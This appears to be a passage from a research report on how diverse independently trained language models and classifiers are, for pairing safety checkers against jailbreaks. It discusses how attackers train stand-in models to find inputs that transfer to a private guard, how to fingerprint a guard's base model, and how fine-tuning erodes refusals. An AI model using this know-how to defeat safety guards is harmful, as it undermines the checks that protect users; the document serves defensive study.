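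| Kind of sentence | Example of a false implication | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | "The nurse called the baker", so the baker called the nurse | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | "The nurse beside the baker called the pilot", so the pilot called the baker | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | "The nurse called the baker who the pilot knew", so the baker called the pilot | 9% | 33% | 67% |
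| Conjunction | "The nurse called the baker and the pilot", so the baker called the pilot | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | "The nurse was called by the baker", so the nurse called the baker | 0% | 1% | 4% |

How much a second model would add depends on θ_*b*(*x*), the share of fine-tuning runs from this one base model that fail on *x*. All 100 models were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples in the ordinary test, so θ_*b* is close to 0 for about two thirds of them. All 100 were wrong on 526 examples, about 5%, where θ_*b* must be close to 1. Another fine-tuning run could make a difference only on the remaining 28%.

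The mean accuracies in the table also limit how much a second run can help. If *p* is the average of θ_*b* over a set of inputs, a second run catches on average

1 − E[θ_*b*²]/*p*

of the first run's failures. The average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average, so this is at most 1 − *p*, the mean accuracy. For swapped sentences, a second run of BERT therefore catches at most 19% of the first run's failures on average. For conjunctions the limit is 45%, and for passives it is 1%.

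The ordinary test gives a similar figure. Two models gave different labels on 6.9% of the examples on average, and the first model was wrong and the second right in at most half of those cases. That is about 3.5% of all examples, compared with a typical error rate of 16%, so a second run catches at most about 22% of the first run's errors. This limit is roughly a fifth on both tests, even though the scores hardly vary on one and vary widely on the other.

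A wide range of scores makes selection worthwhile. A developer who knows that swapped sentences matter can test all 100 models on them and keep the one that scores 66%. This works better than combining several random runs, but it only works for weaknesses someone has thought to test. The developer could also add examples of the weakness to the fine-tuning data. McCoy and colleagues suggested that training data with a wider range of sentence structures would make runs more consistent, so here too, better training data might reduce diversity.

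### Why the runs use different strategies

McCoy and colleagues suspected that training can end at many equally good solutions, and that small chance differences determine which one a run reaches. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) examined this with the same 100 models.

Their method uses the loss, a number that measures how wrong a model's outputs are and that training tries to reduce. Suppose *w*_A and *w*_B are the weights of two trained models. Mixing them in varying proportions gives a series of new models on the straight line between the two:

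*w*(α) = α*w*_A + (1 − α)*w*_B, with α between 0 and 1.

If the loss stays as low along the whole line as at the ends, the two models have linear mode connectivity, and researchers say they lie in the same low-loss region, or basin. If the loss rises in between, a barrier separates them.

Juneja and colleagues first compared the five models that did best on the shortcut sentences with the five that did worst. Models within each group were well connected to one another, but barriers separated the two groups. The researchers then measured the largest barrier between every pair of the 100 models and grouped the models accordingly. Twelve formed a separate cluster. They averaged about 10% accuracy on the shortcut sentences, compared with 30% for the other 88, but did almost as well on ordinary examples (83.9% against 84.4%). Most of the models in the larger cluster seemed to use sentence structure,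 while the twelve treated a sentence more like an unordered bag of words.

The twelve models in the smaller cluster did worse on some sentences but tended to do better on those that expose another shortcut, which is to assume that a sentence implies every clause inside it. A model using this shortcut would conclude from "If the nurse slept, the baker left" that the nurse slept. The twelve may have done better because they had not learned to recognise clauses. Pairing one model from each cluster would add some protection against the errors of both. The gain would be small, because no BERT model averaged above 24% on the sentences that expose this shortcut.

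A developer could use this method to choose a pair of models. The barriers are measured on ordinary held-out data, so the developer doesn't need to know in advance which unusual inputs will cause trouble. The calculation also takes little compute compared with pretraining, since the researchers evaluated mixtures of each pair at steps of a tenth on 512 examples. But it takes several fine-tuning runs to find two models in different regions. If 12% of runs end up in the smaller region, two random runs have only about a 21% chance of being in different regions. On a test of grammatical judgement, only one of 48 runs was in a different region from the rest, which lowers that chance to about 4%.

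Training for longer doesn't necessarily bring the runs together. On a paraphrase task that also produced two clusters, models near the boundary sometimes moved into the larger cluster late in training, but those near the centre of either cluster moved further in. How fine-tuning starts matters more. If the developer first trains only the output layer and then the whole network, the barriers shrink and the clusters largely disappear. Juneja and colleagues note that such models are less useful in an ensemble because they are more alike.

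Regions correlate with strategies, but barriers may not be the cause. The distance between two models' weights also predicted their behaviour well. The regions are separate only along straight lines, since the researchers easily found curved paths between them with nearly constant loss.

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) found where in the networks the difference arises. BERT processes its input in a sequence of twelve layers. The researchers joined the first layers of one fine-tuned model to the last layers of another, using the ten best and ten worst models on the shortcut sentences. Joining models in the early layers barely reduced accuracy. When more than about three quarters of the layers came from the first model, accuracy fell clearly if one model was good and the other bad, but barely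 changed if both were good or both were bad. The fine-tuned models thus shared most of their processing and diverged only near the end. If a weakness lies in the shared early layers, another fine-tuning run is unlikely to remove it.

### Whether heavier pretraining leaves less variety

BERT is from 2018 and had little pretraining by later standards. Longer pretraining may keep all fine-tuning runs in one region. A base model has learned many features that a new task could draw on, and several combinations of them may fit the fine-tuning data equally well. If pretraining stops early, accidents such as data order may determine which combination a run uses. With much more pretraining, one combination may become so clearly the most useful that every run uses it.

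RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT, but its developers pretrained it for longer and with slightly different settings. When Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same task, the resulting models did much better on the shortcut sentences than the BERT models and formed no clear clusters. However, the barriers between them were about as high as those between the BERT models. This result shows that distinct groups can disappear, but not that all fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa lie in one region.

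It is also unclear what the argument predicts for large language models. They usually see most of their pretraining text only once and could still improve with more, so by this reasoning they are more like BERT, and their fine-tuning runs should produce different strategies. But Chang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.984 on jailbreaks between pairs of models that share a base, which suggests that the base almost entirely determines the results, at least for the models and attacks they tested.

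Averaging the weights of two models works only if the loss is low at the midpoint between them. *Olmo 3* reports successfully merging two branches of midtraining, so the branches were probably in the same low-loss region. A developer could also average the weights of two candidate checkers. If the average works as well as either checker, the two may well be using similar strategies, though low loss on ordinary data can't rule out different behaviour on other data.

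The effect of the fine-tuning seed may also depend on the particular base model. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained small language models on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned the models to calculate angles between lines joining cities, using examples that never combined cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere, and tested whether the skill carried over to such combinations.

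Each of seven base models was fine-tuned 14 times, with only the order of the data changed. When a base model led to clearly good or clearly bad results, they varied much less between these runs than between base models. Only base models with middling results were sensitive to data order. The task is artificial and the models are tiny, but the pattern makes sense, since data order can change the result only if the base model hasn't already largely determined it.

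### Newer models and different fine-tuning data

Newer language models also show both large and small effects of the fine-tuning seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), training the same recipe with different seeds changed the benchmark score by about twice the ±3.4-point sampling error from the choice of test questions. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), models fine-tuned with different seeds for an image-understanding competition disagreed on only 16 to 32 of 1,000 predictions. Across all the seeds, predictions changed on 6.2% of the items, and the models agreed on which items were hard.

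Judges can differ more than this, as did the two mentioned earlier whose errors correlated at only 0.36 to 0.39. They were versions of a Qwen model that Hossain and colleagues trained with different seeds. But many of the comparisons in that study were close to a coin toss for small open models, so slight changes in the weights could flip a verdict. This would lower the correlation without giving either judge a skill that the other lacks, which may be why adding the second judge helped so little.

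Changing the fine-tuning data is a bigger step than changing the seed, so it might produce more diversity. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, compared the effects of the seed, the data and the base model on 32 cognitive biases. One such bias is preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate, although the two are equivalent. They fine-tuned each of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three seeds for every combination.

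The seed caused some variation, slightly more in the biases than in abilities such as factual knowledge. But the overall pattern of biases depended mainly on the base model. Models with the same base and different fine-tuning data were more alike than models with the same data and different bases. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining data, so they differ more than two runs of the same recipe would. The researchers fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and so might keep a model closer to its base. But they found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral whose developers had fine-tuned all the weights.

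General instruction data may therefore be a weak source of diversity, even when two datasets look quite different. Data that target a known weakness are more promising because training on them should change the model's behaviour on the inputs that matter, but this study did not test such data.

### Fine-tuning can weaken a guard

For a safety application, the developer also has to check whether the new model is still safe. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on two ordinary instruction datasets, with five seeds for each combination. Neither dataset contained questions about safety. The researchers then gave the models 440 unsafe instructions and recorded the harmfulness score, the share of instructions that a model carried out.

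In every combination, the fine-tuned models were substantially more harmful than the model they started from, but the seed affected how much. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with one billion weights scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another after four passes through the same data. Repeated tests of a single model also varied, so part of this gap may be sampling noise. But random sampling of answers to 440 instructions would rarely produce a gap this large on its own.

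Average scores like these two don't show how well the models would work as a pair, because they don't show how much the models' refusals overlap. A score of 0.73 means the safer model carried out about 321 of the 440 instructions and refused 119. The other carried out about 361 and refused 79. If the safer model also refused all 79 of those instructions, the second model would catch none of the first one's failures, and both would fail on 73% of the instructions. If the refusals didn't overlap, the second model would catch 79 of the 321 failures, about a quarter, and both would fail on 55% of the instructions.

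Even the better case would not be worthwhile if the original model was much safer than both fine-tuned models. A developer who fine-tunes a guard on unrelated data to make it different may just get a worse guard, and narrow fine-tuning can sometimes cause misalignment far outside its subject. Fraser and colleagues found that the content of the data was the main cause of the damage in their experiment. Harmfulness rose far less when they fine-tuned the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions instead of the human-written ones. That is a safer way to make a variant, but it probably also produces less diversity, because the model is learning from text it would have written anyway.

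## Changing the pretraining run

Two models fine-tuned from one base model inherit most of its weaknesses. A new pretraining run might avoid some of them, but it is the most expensive of the four ways to get a second model. The cost is easier to justify if the new model fails on clearly different inputs than the first, and the best evidence on whether it does dates from October 2026.

### One hundred and fifty models trained to refuse

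Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection of small language models for comparing pretraining datasets. They used 25 recipes that differ only in the sources of the pretraining text and how its compilers filtered, deduplicated and mixed it. For each recipe, the collection contains three base models with one billion weights each, each trained with a different seed. The team gave each of these 75 base models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

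The team counted any response other than a refusal as a failure. The correlations given earlier, 0.984 for shared-base pairs and 0.811 for separate-run pairs, are averages over the 25 recipes. For models with different pretraining data, the correlation was 0.779. The three correlations ranked in the same order for every recipe. A new pretraining run of the same recipe changed the pattern of failures much more than a new fine-tuning run did, and changing the pretraining data as well changed it only slightly more.

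If the models' failure rates vary about equally across prompts, these correlations divide the variation into four parts. About 78% of it is common to all the models, 3% depends on the pretraining data, 17% on the particular pretraining run and 2% on the fine-tuning run. The first two parts correspond roughly to Var(θ) in the formula for joint failures, and the 17% to the extra term for shared-base pairs. Two models from separate pretraining runs on the same data don't share the 17%, but they still share the first two parts, which total 81%.

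Much of the overlap in the models' failures arises because some attacks are strong against any model and some requests are hard for any model to refuse. To remove these effects, the team took 1,212 prompts that each combined one of 91 attack templates with one of 300 requests, then subtracted the estimated average effect of each template and each request. This widened the gap between shared-base and separate-run correlations on these prompts from 0.210 to 0.525. A model's pretraining run therefore strongly affects which combinations of template and request defeat it.

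In one recipe, the team also replaced the safety data with other publicly available safety data. The gap hardly changed (0.178 compared with 0.175), so it is not specific to one safety dataset.

The pretraining data mattered more for how often a model failed, explaining about 49% of the variation in average failure rates. The pretraining run explained 32% and the fine-tuning run 19%, though the uncertainty in these shares is large. A developer who wants a safer model should therefore look at the data, but a new pretraining run provides most of the available difference in which prompts a second model fails on, at least among these 25 datasets.

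### Running the same seed again

Two runs with the same seed can still differ, because the order in which processors add up long lists of numbers can change from one run to the next. The processors round as they go, so a different order can change the last digit of the total. Training amplifies such tiny differences, much as it amplified the single changed bit in Summers and Dinneen's experiment.

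Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more, with the same starting weights and data order. Using the same seed did not make the three base models identical. Pairs of models built on different bases among the three correlated at 0.844 on average, only 0.030 above pairs from ordinary separate runs and far below the 0.984 of pairs that shared a base. Even models built on the two reruns, which used the same hardware and software as each other, correlated at only 0.851.

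The team also trained two partial reruns to compare runs with the same starting weights but different data orders, and the reverse. Sharing either one made no detectable difference. Both kinds of pair correlated at 0.822, compared with 0.823 for pairs that shared neither.

Pairs of models that share a base fail alike because they inherit the same trained weights, and the seed number explains very little of the similarity. Rerunning the same job with the same seed produces a model almost as different from the original as a new seed would. A developer who loses a model therefore can't count on the seed to recreate it. All the reruns replicated a single base model, so the exact figures may not hold for others.

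A profile is also distinctive enough to identify the pretraining run it came from. The team took one fine-tuned model from each of the 75 runs as a reference and matched the other model from each run to the reference with the most similar profile. All 75 matches were correct, and 50 randomly chosen prompts were enough for 98% accuracy on average. Someone who buys two checkers could try the same test to see whether they share a base model. An attacker could also use it to find out which public model a private guard was built on. But the team's result covers only models with the same kind of fine-tuning, and heavier or more varied fine-tuning may make the matching less accurate.

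### The prompts that defeat a model most often

The benefit was small on the prompts that matter most, although a correlation of 0.811 suggests a useful amount of diversity. For each pair of models, the team picked the 10% of prompts on which the first model failed most often and compared the two models' failure rates on them. They used half of the first model's responses to pick the prompts and the other half to measure its failure rate, so that chance failures in the first half could not inflate that rate.

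| What the two models share | Correlation | Second model's failure rate on the first's worst prompts, relative to the first | Prompts that nearly always defeat the first and also nearly always defeat the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.984 | 99.4% | 75.0% |
| Recipe only | 0.811 | 93.1% | 60.9% |
| Neither pretraining data nor run | 0.779 | 91.9% | 58.7% |

A model from a separate run thus failed only about 7% less often on those prompts. Both results can be true because the correlation describes how failure rates vary around their average, and the average was high. Suppose both models fail at an average rate *m*, their profiles correlate at *r*, and the first model fails at rate *a* on its worst prompts. If the relation between the profiles is roughly linear and they vary equally, the second model's expected failure rate on those prompts is

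*m* + *r*(*a* − *m*),

which is lower than *a* by a fraction

(1 − *r*)(1 − *m*/*a*).

The average failure rate, *m*, was 0.53 by WildGuard's labels. If *a* is 0.95, a correlation of 0.811 gives a reduction of about 8%, close to what the team measured. The reduction is small because the second model's failure rate falls only part of the way from *a* towards the average, and the average model already fails on more than half of the attempts.

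A second model could help more if the models were better defended. As *m* approaches zero, the reduction approaches 1 − *r*, or 19%. The correct figure for Chang and colleagues' models may also be somewhat above 7%, because the audit of WildGuard's labels put the average failure rate at only 28%. But even with a 19% reduction, the second model would still fail on four fifths of the attempts that defeat the first.

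The reduction in joint failures over the whole set of prompts is also small. When an attacker gets one attempt at each model, a separate run lowers the rate of joint failure by about 0.173 times the variance of the failure rates. Those rates lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.53, so their variance cannot exceed 0.25 and the reduction is at most about four percentage points. It is probably much smaller, because the variance reaches its maximum only if every prompt works either always or never.

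Someone defending a system should rely on the failure rates on the worst prompts, because an attacker will first try whatever worked on a similar model. The correlation is more useful for finding where differences between models come from, or for choosing between candidate pairs with similar failure rates.

The last column of the table looks more encouraging, partly because it counts a prompt only if it succeeds in at least nine attempts out of ten. A prompt that drops from 95% to 85% on the second model no longer counts, although an attacker would hardly notice the difference. Sampling noise also pushes some prompts across the threshold, which helps to explain why even nearly identical models agree on only three quarters of the prompts.

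Separate pretraining runs change the ranking of attacks. The best of the 91 templates on one model was also the best on its partner in 67% of shared-base pairs but only 27% of separate-run pairs. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed on its partner 2.2% of the time in shared-base pairs and 25.3% in separate-run pairs. This could help a defender if the attacker has only one attempt and has practised on a model from a different run. An attacker with more attempts can try the other templates in order.

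It also means that tests of one run don't reliably predict how another will behave. A developer who deploys models from two runs has to search for attacks on each, and should test every successful attack on both.

### What earlier studies of BERT found

Two older projects pretrained BERT many times, and their results seem to support the opposite conclusion about fine-tuning. Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, pretrained five sizes of BERT with ten seeds each and fine-tuned every base model five times on each of three tasks. One task was to judge whether one sentence implies another. On ordinary held-out examples of that task, the predictions of two fine-tuned versions of the same base model differed 7.2% to 8.6% of the time, depending on model size. For versions from different pretraining runs, they differed 10.1% to 10.7% of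 the time. Changing the fine-tuning seed thus produced most of the disagreement, and changing the pretraining seed added two or three percentage points.

They also split the average error rate into three parts, which fit the formulas for joint failures exactly:

*p* = E[θ²] + *P* + *F*.

Here *P* is the variance between pretraining runs, and *F* is the variance between fine-tuning runs from one base model. Two models from separate pretraining runs both fail with probability E[θ²], and two from the same base both fail with probability E[θ²] + *P*. For the largest BERT, E[θ²] was 0.111, *P* was 0.007 and *F* was 0.043. A second model fine-tuned from the same base would be right on *F*/*p*, or 27%, of the inputs the first got wrong, and a model from a separate pretraining run would be right on (*P* + *F*)/*p*, or 31%. The table gives the same calculation for all five sizes.

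| BERT size | Error rate | Errors caught by a second model from the same base | Errors caught by a model from a separate run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 25.6% | 14% | 21% |
| Small | 23.2% | 16% | 23% |
| Medium | 21.1% | 19% | 26% |
| Base | 18.7% | 23% | 28% |
| Large | 16.1% | 27% | 31% |

For the largest model, a whole new pretraining run adds about four percentage points, at extra cost. Across tasks, fine-tuning variance was two to eight times pretraining variance, and the ratio was greater for larger models.

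Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, released 25 pretraining runs of the standard-sized BERT and found a larger effect on unfamiliar inputs. On a challenge set of sentence pairs built to expose shortcuts, fine-tuned models disagreed 12% of the time if they came from the same pretraining run and 18% if they came from different ones, an increase of half. In the ordinary test by Zhong and colleagues, a new pretraining run raised disagreement between models of this size by only about a quarter, from 8.5% to 10.6%.

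The pretraining run also affected how far a model relied on gender stereotypes. Sellam and colleagues trained systems on top of the 25 base models to work out which person a pronoun refers to. They measured the correlation between each system's preference for "he" or "she" and the real share of men and women in an occupation. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed, while accuracy stayed near 62.6%. D'Amour and colleagues had found the same kind of variation in a smaller set of models.

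These results still differ greatly from the jailbreak results. Zhong and colleagues found that the fine-tuning run mattered more than the pretraining run, while Chang and colleagues found that the fine-tuning run hardly mattered for jailbreaks. The type of input explains part of the difference, because the pretraining run mattered more on the challenge set than on ordinary examples, and jailbreaks are even less like ordinary examples. But it can't explain all of it, because the fine-tuning run still produced most of the disagreement on the challenge set.

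Fine-tuning also differed between the two cases. BERT was given a new task and a new output layer with random starting weights, so chance could affect the results considerably. The models in the jailbreak study kept their existing output layer, and only the order of the examples changed between fine-tuning runs.

The measurements differ too. A BERT classifier gives one label per input, so a slight change in its weights can flip a borderline example from right to wrong, which Zhong and colleagues would count in full. A similar change in a chatbot might move its failure rate on a prompt from 50% to 55%, which barely affects a correlation. No study has applied both measures to the same models, so the exact contribution of each cause to the contrast is unknown.

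If a developer builds a guard by adding a new classifier to a base model and expects attacks similar to the training examples, fine-tuning alone can probably provide a fair amount of variety, as in the BERT case. A chatbot used as a guard against unfamiliar attacks is closer to the case that Chang and colleagues studied. A later section covers comparisons of pretraining and fine-tuning seeds for reward models.

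### Whether larger models become more alike

All of these models are small by current standards. If models trained with the same recipe become more alike as they get larger, a second pretraining run would add less diversity at larger sizes, where it is also more expensive.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, examined this with models of 14 million to 410 million weights. They compared the probabilities that two models, *p* and *p*′, assign to each possible next token *s*, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

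*D* = Σ *p*(*s*) log(*p*(*s*)/*p*′(*s*)).

This measure is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. Training went through four phases. For the first 16 steps, every model gave all tokens nearly equal probability. Up to about step 256, the models quickly became more alike as they learned how common each word is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as they began to use the surrounding text in different ways. Over the rest of the 143,000 steps, they slowly became more alike again. Their predictions of real text kept improving throughout training, so models can get better while growing less similar to one another.

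In the last phase, the larger models converged again faster, and the smallest ones never did. Predictions of frequent words and of function words such as "the" became similar, while predictions of nouns, verbs and rare words stayed further apart. For rare words, the models were less alike at the end of training than before it began. If this continues in larger models, they may agree almost completely on ordinary text and still differ on unusual inputs, where attacks are likely to be. This is a guess, because predicting the next token in ordinary text is very different from deciding how to handle harmful requests.

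The models came from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a collection with ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes. Accuracy was generally consistent across runs, but individual answers varied more. On multiple-choice questions, Cohen's κ between the answers of two runs settled at about 0.5 early in training and stayed there. This κ compares answers, so two models that give different wrong answers count as disagreeing. At the largest size, two of the ten runs were outliers in accuracy, and both had sudden jumps in loss during training. A developer who pays for a second pretraining run may therefore get a weak checker.

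Scale can affect the probability that a run learns a skill at all. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that scores on certain tests form two groups across seeds, with few runs in between. To save compute, they gave part of a pretrained Qwen model new random weights, including its output layer, instead of running full pretraining. They then continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions, using 80 seeds. With 10% questions in the training data, the runs of a model with 0.5 billion weights split into two groups. One group failed to answer in the required format and scored near zero, while the other scored at least the 25% expected from guessing. All the runs of a model with 1.5 billion weights scored around 25% or more.

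A larger model removed the difference between runs in that experiment, but created one in another, in which the team trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions. The training examples fit two rules. One rule moves the grammatically correct verb, and the other moves the first verb in the sentence. With three layers, most models scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules, because they applied neither consistently. With six layers, most runs learned the correct rule thoroughly and scored 100%, while some learned the other and scored 0%.

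Zhao and colleagues conclude that the probability of learning a skill rises gradually with scale, even where a single run appears to acquire it suddenly. Runs of one recipe would then differ most on skills that are just within the model's reach. If 20% of runs lack a skill entirely, the failure share is 0.2 on every input that requires it, and two separate runs both lack it only 4% of the time. This is close to the even case, where a second run helps most. As models grow, runs would stop differing on easy skills and start differing on harder ones.

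The jailbreak study's results show no clear trend with model size. Pairs of models from separate runs, all with the same recipe, correlated at 0.784 for models with 150 million weights, 0.770 for 300 million and 0.814 for one billion. The largest models were slightly more alike, but three sizes are too few to extrapolate from. No comparison of this kind appears to exist for frontier models, which are far larger and get much more safety training.

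### What a second run costs

The main reason is the price. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a suite of language models for research, estimated that training the suite with 25 seeds would cost about $10 million, and each model was trained only once instead. Van der Wal and colleagues later added more seeds, but could afford them only for the five smaller sizes.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, pretrained ten models with seven billion weights each, changing only the starting weights. Each run used 256 A100 processors for 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds, or about 15,300 processor-hours. Each model trained on only 210 billion tokens, whereas OLMo 2, an open model with one billion weights, trained on about 4 trillion. At that length, each of the ten runs would have taken roughly 290,000 processor-hours.

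The standard deviation across the ten runs was below one percentage point on most benchmarks. A natural next step would be to give the ten models safety training and test them on the same attacks, but van der Wal and colleagues noted in 2025 that the models were not public.

Instead of paying for a second pretraining run, a developer may be able to use an open base model from another developer. In the jailbreak study, models with different pretraining data were slightly less alike than separate runs of one recipe, so such a model should provide at least as much diversity as a second run. The open model still has to be good enough for the job, and the developer has to trust whoever made it.

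### Branching late in pretraining

If the second model has to come from the developer's own recipe, branching late in pretraining is a compromise that takes less compute than a full second run. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tested branches that differ in their data. They made six branches from a one-billion-weight OLMo 2 model that had trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each branch on another 500 million tokens, about 1% of the total, from a single kind of text such as general web pages, mathematics or discussions of harmful requests. They then gave all six identical fine-tuning on example answers, including refusals.

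At that point the branches were within about one point of one another in refusal rates, general ability and instruction-following. The team then trained them further on pairs of better and worse answers, chosen for helpfulness. This reduced refusals in every branch, but by different amounts. The share of harmful requests refused fell by 32.2 points in the web-text branch and by 24.0 in the safety-text branch. Reinforcement learning on arithmetic also lowered the share, by 16.9 and 6.1 points respectively.

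The team trained two branches on the same web and safety texts in opposite orders. The branch that ended with web text lost far more of its refusals than the branch that ended with safety text. But the latter also refused more harmless requests, so its caution was not very precise.

The experiment shows that a branch that takes about 1% of pretraining can lead to a measurable difference in the finished models. The difference may appear only after later stages of training, so a developer building a set of checkers should compare the finished models and not rely on tests halfway through.

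However, the effect faded as the branching point moved later. The safety-text branch's advantage was 9.1 points when the team branched at 49 billion tokens, about 3 points at 504 billion and only 0.5 at 4 trillion, always with the same 500 million tokens of separate training. Shortening the separate stage at the early branching point similarly reduced the advantage. The effect seems to depend on the size of the separate stage relative to the training before it, and the difference was clear only when the stage was between 0.1% and 1% of that training. For a model that has already seen 4 trillion tokens, 1% would be 40 billion, which is still a small part of the total training cost.

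Sellam and colleagues also changed behaviour with a small amount of late training. They continued pretraining each BERT model for 50,000 steps, 2.5% of the original run, on text in which they had randomly swapped male and female pronouns. The average correlation with occupational gender statistics fell from 0.42 to 0.26. Pretraining new models from scratch on the altered text lowered it to 0.19, but the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

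Both experiments changed the content of the late data and measured averages. Neither tested whether two branches fail on different inputs, or whether changing only the seed late in training would be enough. Late branches would probably be less diverse than full new runs. The models that Fehlauer and colleagues studied diverged most sharply before step 2,000, or roughly 4 billion tokens, and late branches share that period. Lu and colleagues also cite earlier findings that models that share a training path tend to end in the same low-loss region.

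The correlation for late branches on jailbreaks is probably between 0.984, the figure for pairs that share a base, and 0.811, the figure for separate runs. A developer who has kept intermediate checkpoints can measure it by branching at several points, giving every branch the same safety training and comparing their failure rates on each prompt.

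## Testing the models against an outside attacker who adapts

Chang and colleagues tested their models with jailbreaks that others had already published. An attacker with a particular target can also search for new inputs that defeat it and change tactics when the defence changes. Researchers call such an attacker an adaptive adversary.

If the defender can easily produce new runs, so can an attacker who knows the recipe. The attacker can use the same recipe to train private copies as stand-ins, look for inputs that defeat most of them, and only then try those inputs on the real system.

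The fraction of stand-ins that an input defeats is an estimate of its failure share, θ(*x*). An input with a failure share of 0.5 defeats a single stand-in half the time but defeats all ten in a set of ten less than one time in 1,000. An input that defeats all ten will probably defeat the defender's model too.

An attacker can cheaply copy a small classifier trained from scratch. The same is true of a guard that the defender fine-tuned from a public base model, because the attacker can download that base. Few attackers could afford to copy a large base model that the defender keeps private. They could still practise on other models, though, and in Chang and colleagues' tests, models from separate runs failed only about 7% less often on each other's worst prompts.

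### Attacks on Gmail's file-type classifier

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tried this approach on a system in everyday use. Gmail checks attachments for malicious software. Thorough scanning is slow, so a small neural network called Magika helps identify each file's type, and Gmail sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. If Magika gets the type wrong, the file may go to a scanner that can't recognise the threat. Google had published Magika's weights, and Gmail was using them at the time of the study.

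The team measured how often changing a few bytes of a file caused Magika to misidentify it. They used 1,130 files, ten of each type Magika recognised at the time. When they used Magika's real weights, changing ten bytes caused a misidentification in at least 90% of cases. With Gmail's permission, they also got a malicious file past the whole system to one of their own accounts.

The simplest remedy was to retrain Magika with another seed and keep the new weights private. Attacks that changed ten bytes then succeeded only 35% of the time when the attacker had one stand-in model. But the success rate rose as the attacker trained more stand-ins and looked for changes that worked on all of them, and it eventually approached the rate for attacks on the real weights. The attacker didn't need the defender's exact training data, only files from similar sources.

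These figures also limit how much a second private copy could help. Suppose the defender runs two copies with different seeds, and an attack has to fool both. By the formula for joint failures, if a share *p* of the attacks fools an average copy, a share of at least *p*² fools both on average. If *p* is 35%, between 12% and 35% of the attacks fool both, so the second copy might be worth having. If more stand-ins raise *p* to 90%, at least 81% of the attacks fool both, and the second copy hardly matters.

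Changing the architecture as well as the seed made single stand-ins less effective, but the attacker could respond by training stand-ins with several architectures, which improved the attacks but didn't guarantee success. All the architectures in this test were variations on Magika's own design, with different numbers and sizes of layers, so a completely different kind of model might resist the attacks better.

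Nasr and colleagues then tried hiding which parts of a file the private model reads, which again made attacks from a single stand-in much less effective. But when the attacker trained up to 4,096 stand-ins, each with a different guess at the hidden settings, the success rate rose above 90%. An attacker who first sent test files to the deployed model could narrow down the settings and needed fewer stand-ins.

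Training the private model on examples of attacks worked only when the attacker changed no more bytes than had been changed in those examples. When the attacker changed more, nearly every attack succeeded. The training also lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the examples had ten changed bytes, and to below 90% when they had fifteen. Even the two-point drop is serious for a service that handles billions of emails.

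### A secret key instead of a secret seed

The defence that Google finally deployed scrambles each file's bytes with a secret key before the classifier processes them, and the classifier is trained on files scrambled the same way. Nasr and colleagues scrambled the bytes with a single round of AES, a standard encryption method that works in repeated rounds, because more rounds destroyed too much of the pattern that the classifier needs.

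The attacker in this test knew the method and trained 512 stand-in models, each with its own key and seed. Attacks that changed 50 bytes succeeded 20% of the time. Some of those successes may be ordinary classifier mistakes, since changing that many bytes at random also causes errors. The method's scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

A key and a seed are both secret numbers, and in both cases the attacker knows everything else. The seed gave weak protection because the same inputs defeat models trained with most seeds. The key worked better because inputs that work against many keys are harder to find. The developer therefore needs to estimate how high the failure share can get across all possible values of the secret. The number of possible values matters much less, as long as the attacker can't try them all.

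In *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019) worked out how a limit on this failure share can protect a whole system. Their system sorts images into classes using *M* small classifiers. For each classifier, the defender secretly splits the classes into two random groups and trains it to tell which group an image belongs to, so every class has its own secret pattern of *M* answers. The system chooses the class whose pattern best matches the classifiers' answers, but declines to answer unless the share of mismatches is below a threshold *r*.

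Now suppose an attacker wants the system to mistake one class for another. Consider only the random classifiers that put those two classes in different groups. If every change the attacker could make leaves at least a share δ of them unaffected, and δ/2 is greater than *r*, the chance of success is below

exp(−2*M*(δ/2 − *r*)²).

With δ = 0.3 and *r* = 0.05, this is 1.8% for 200 classifiers and 0.03% for 400. With δ = 0.1 and the same *r*, the formula gives no guarantee, however many classifiers there are. Adding models helps only if no input defeats nearly all of them.

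Shi and colleagues had to assume that δ is large enough. When they checked this assumption on CIFAR-10, it held for most pairs of classes, but many images were vulnerable when the attacker aimed for the class "frog". The proof also covers only an attacker who prepares all queries before seeing any answers.

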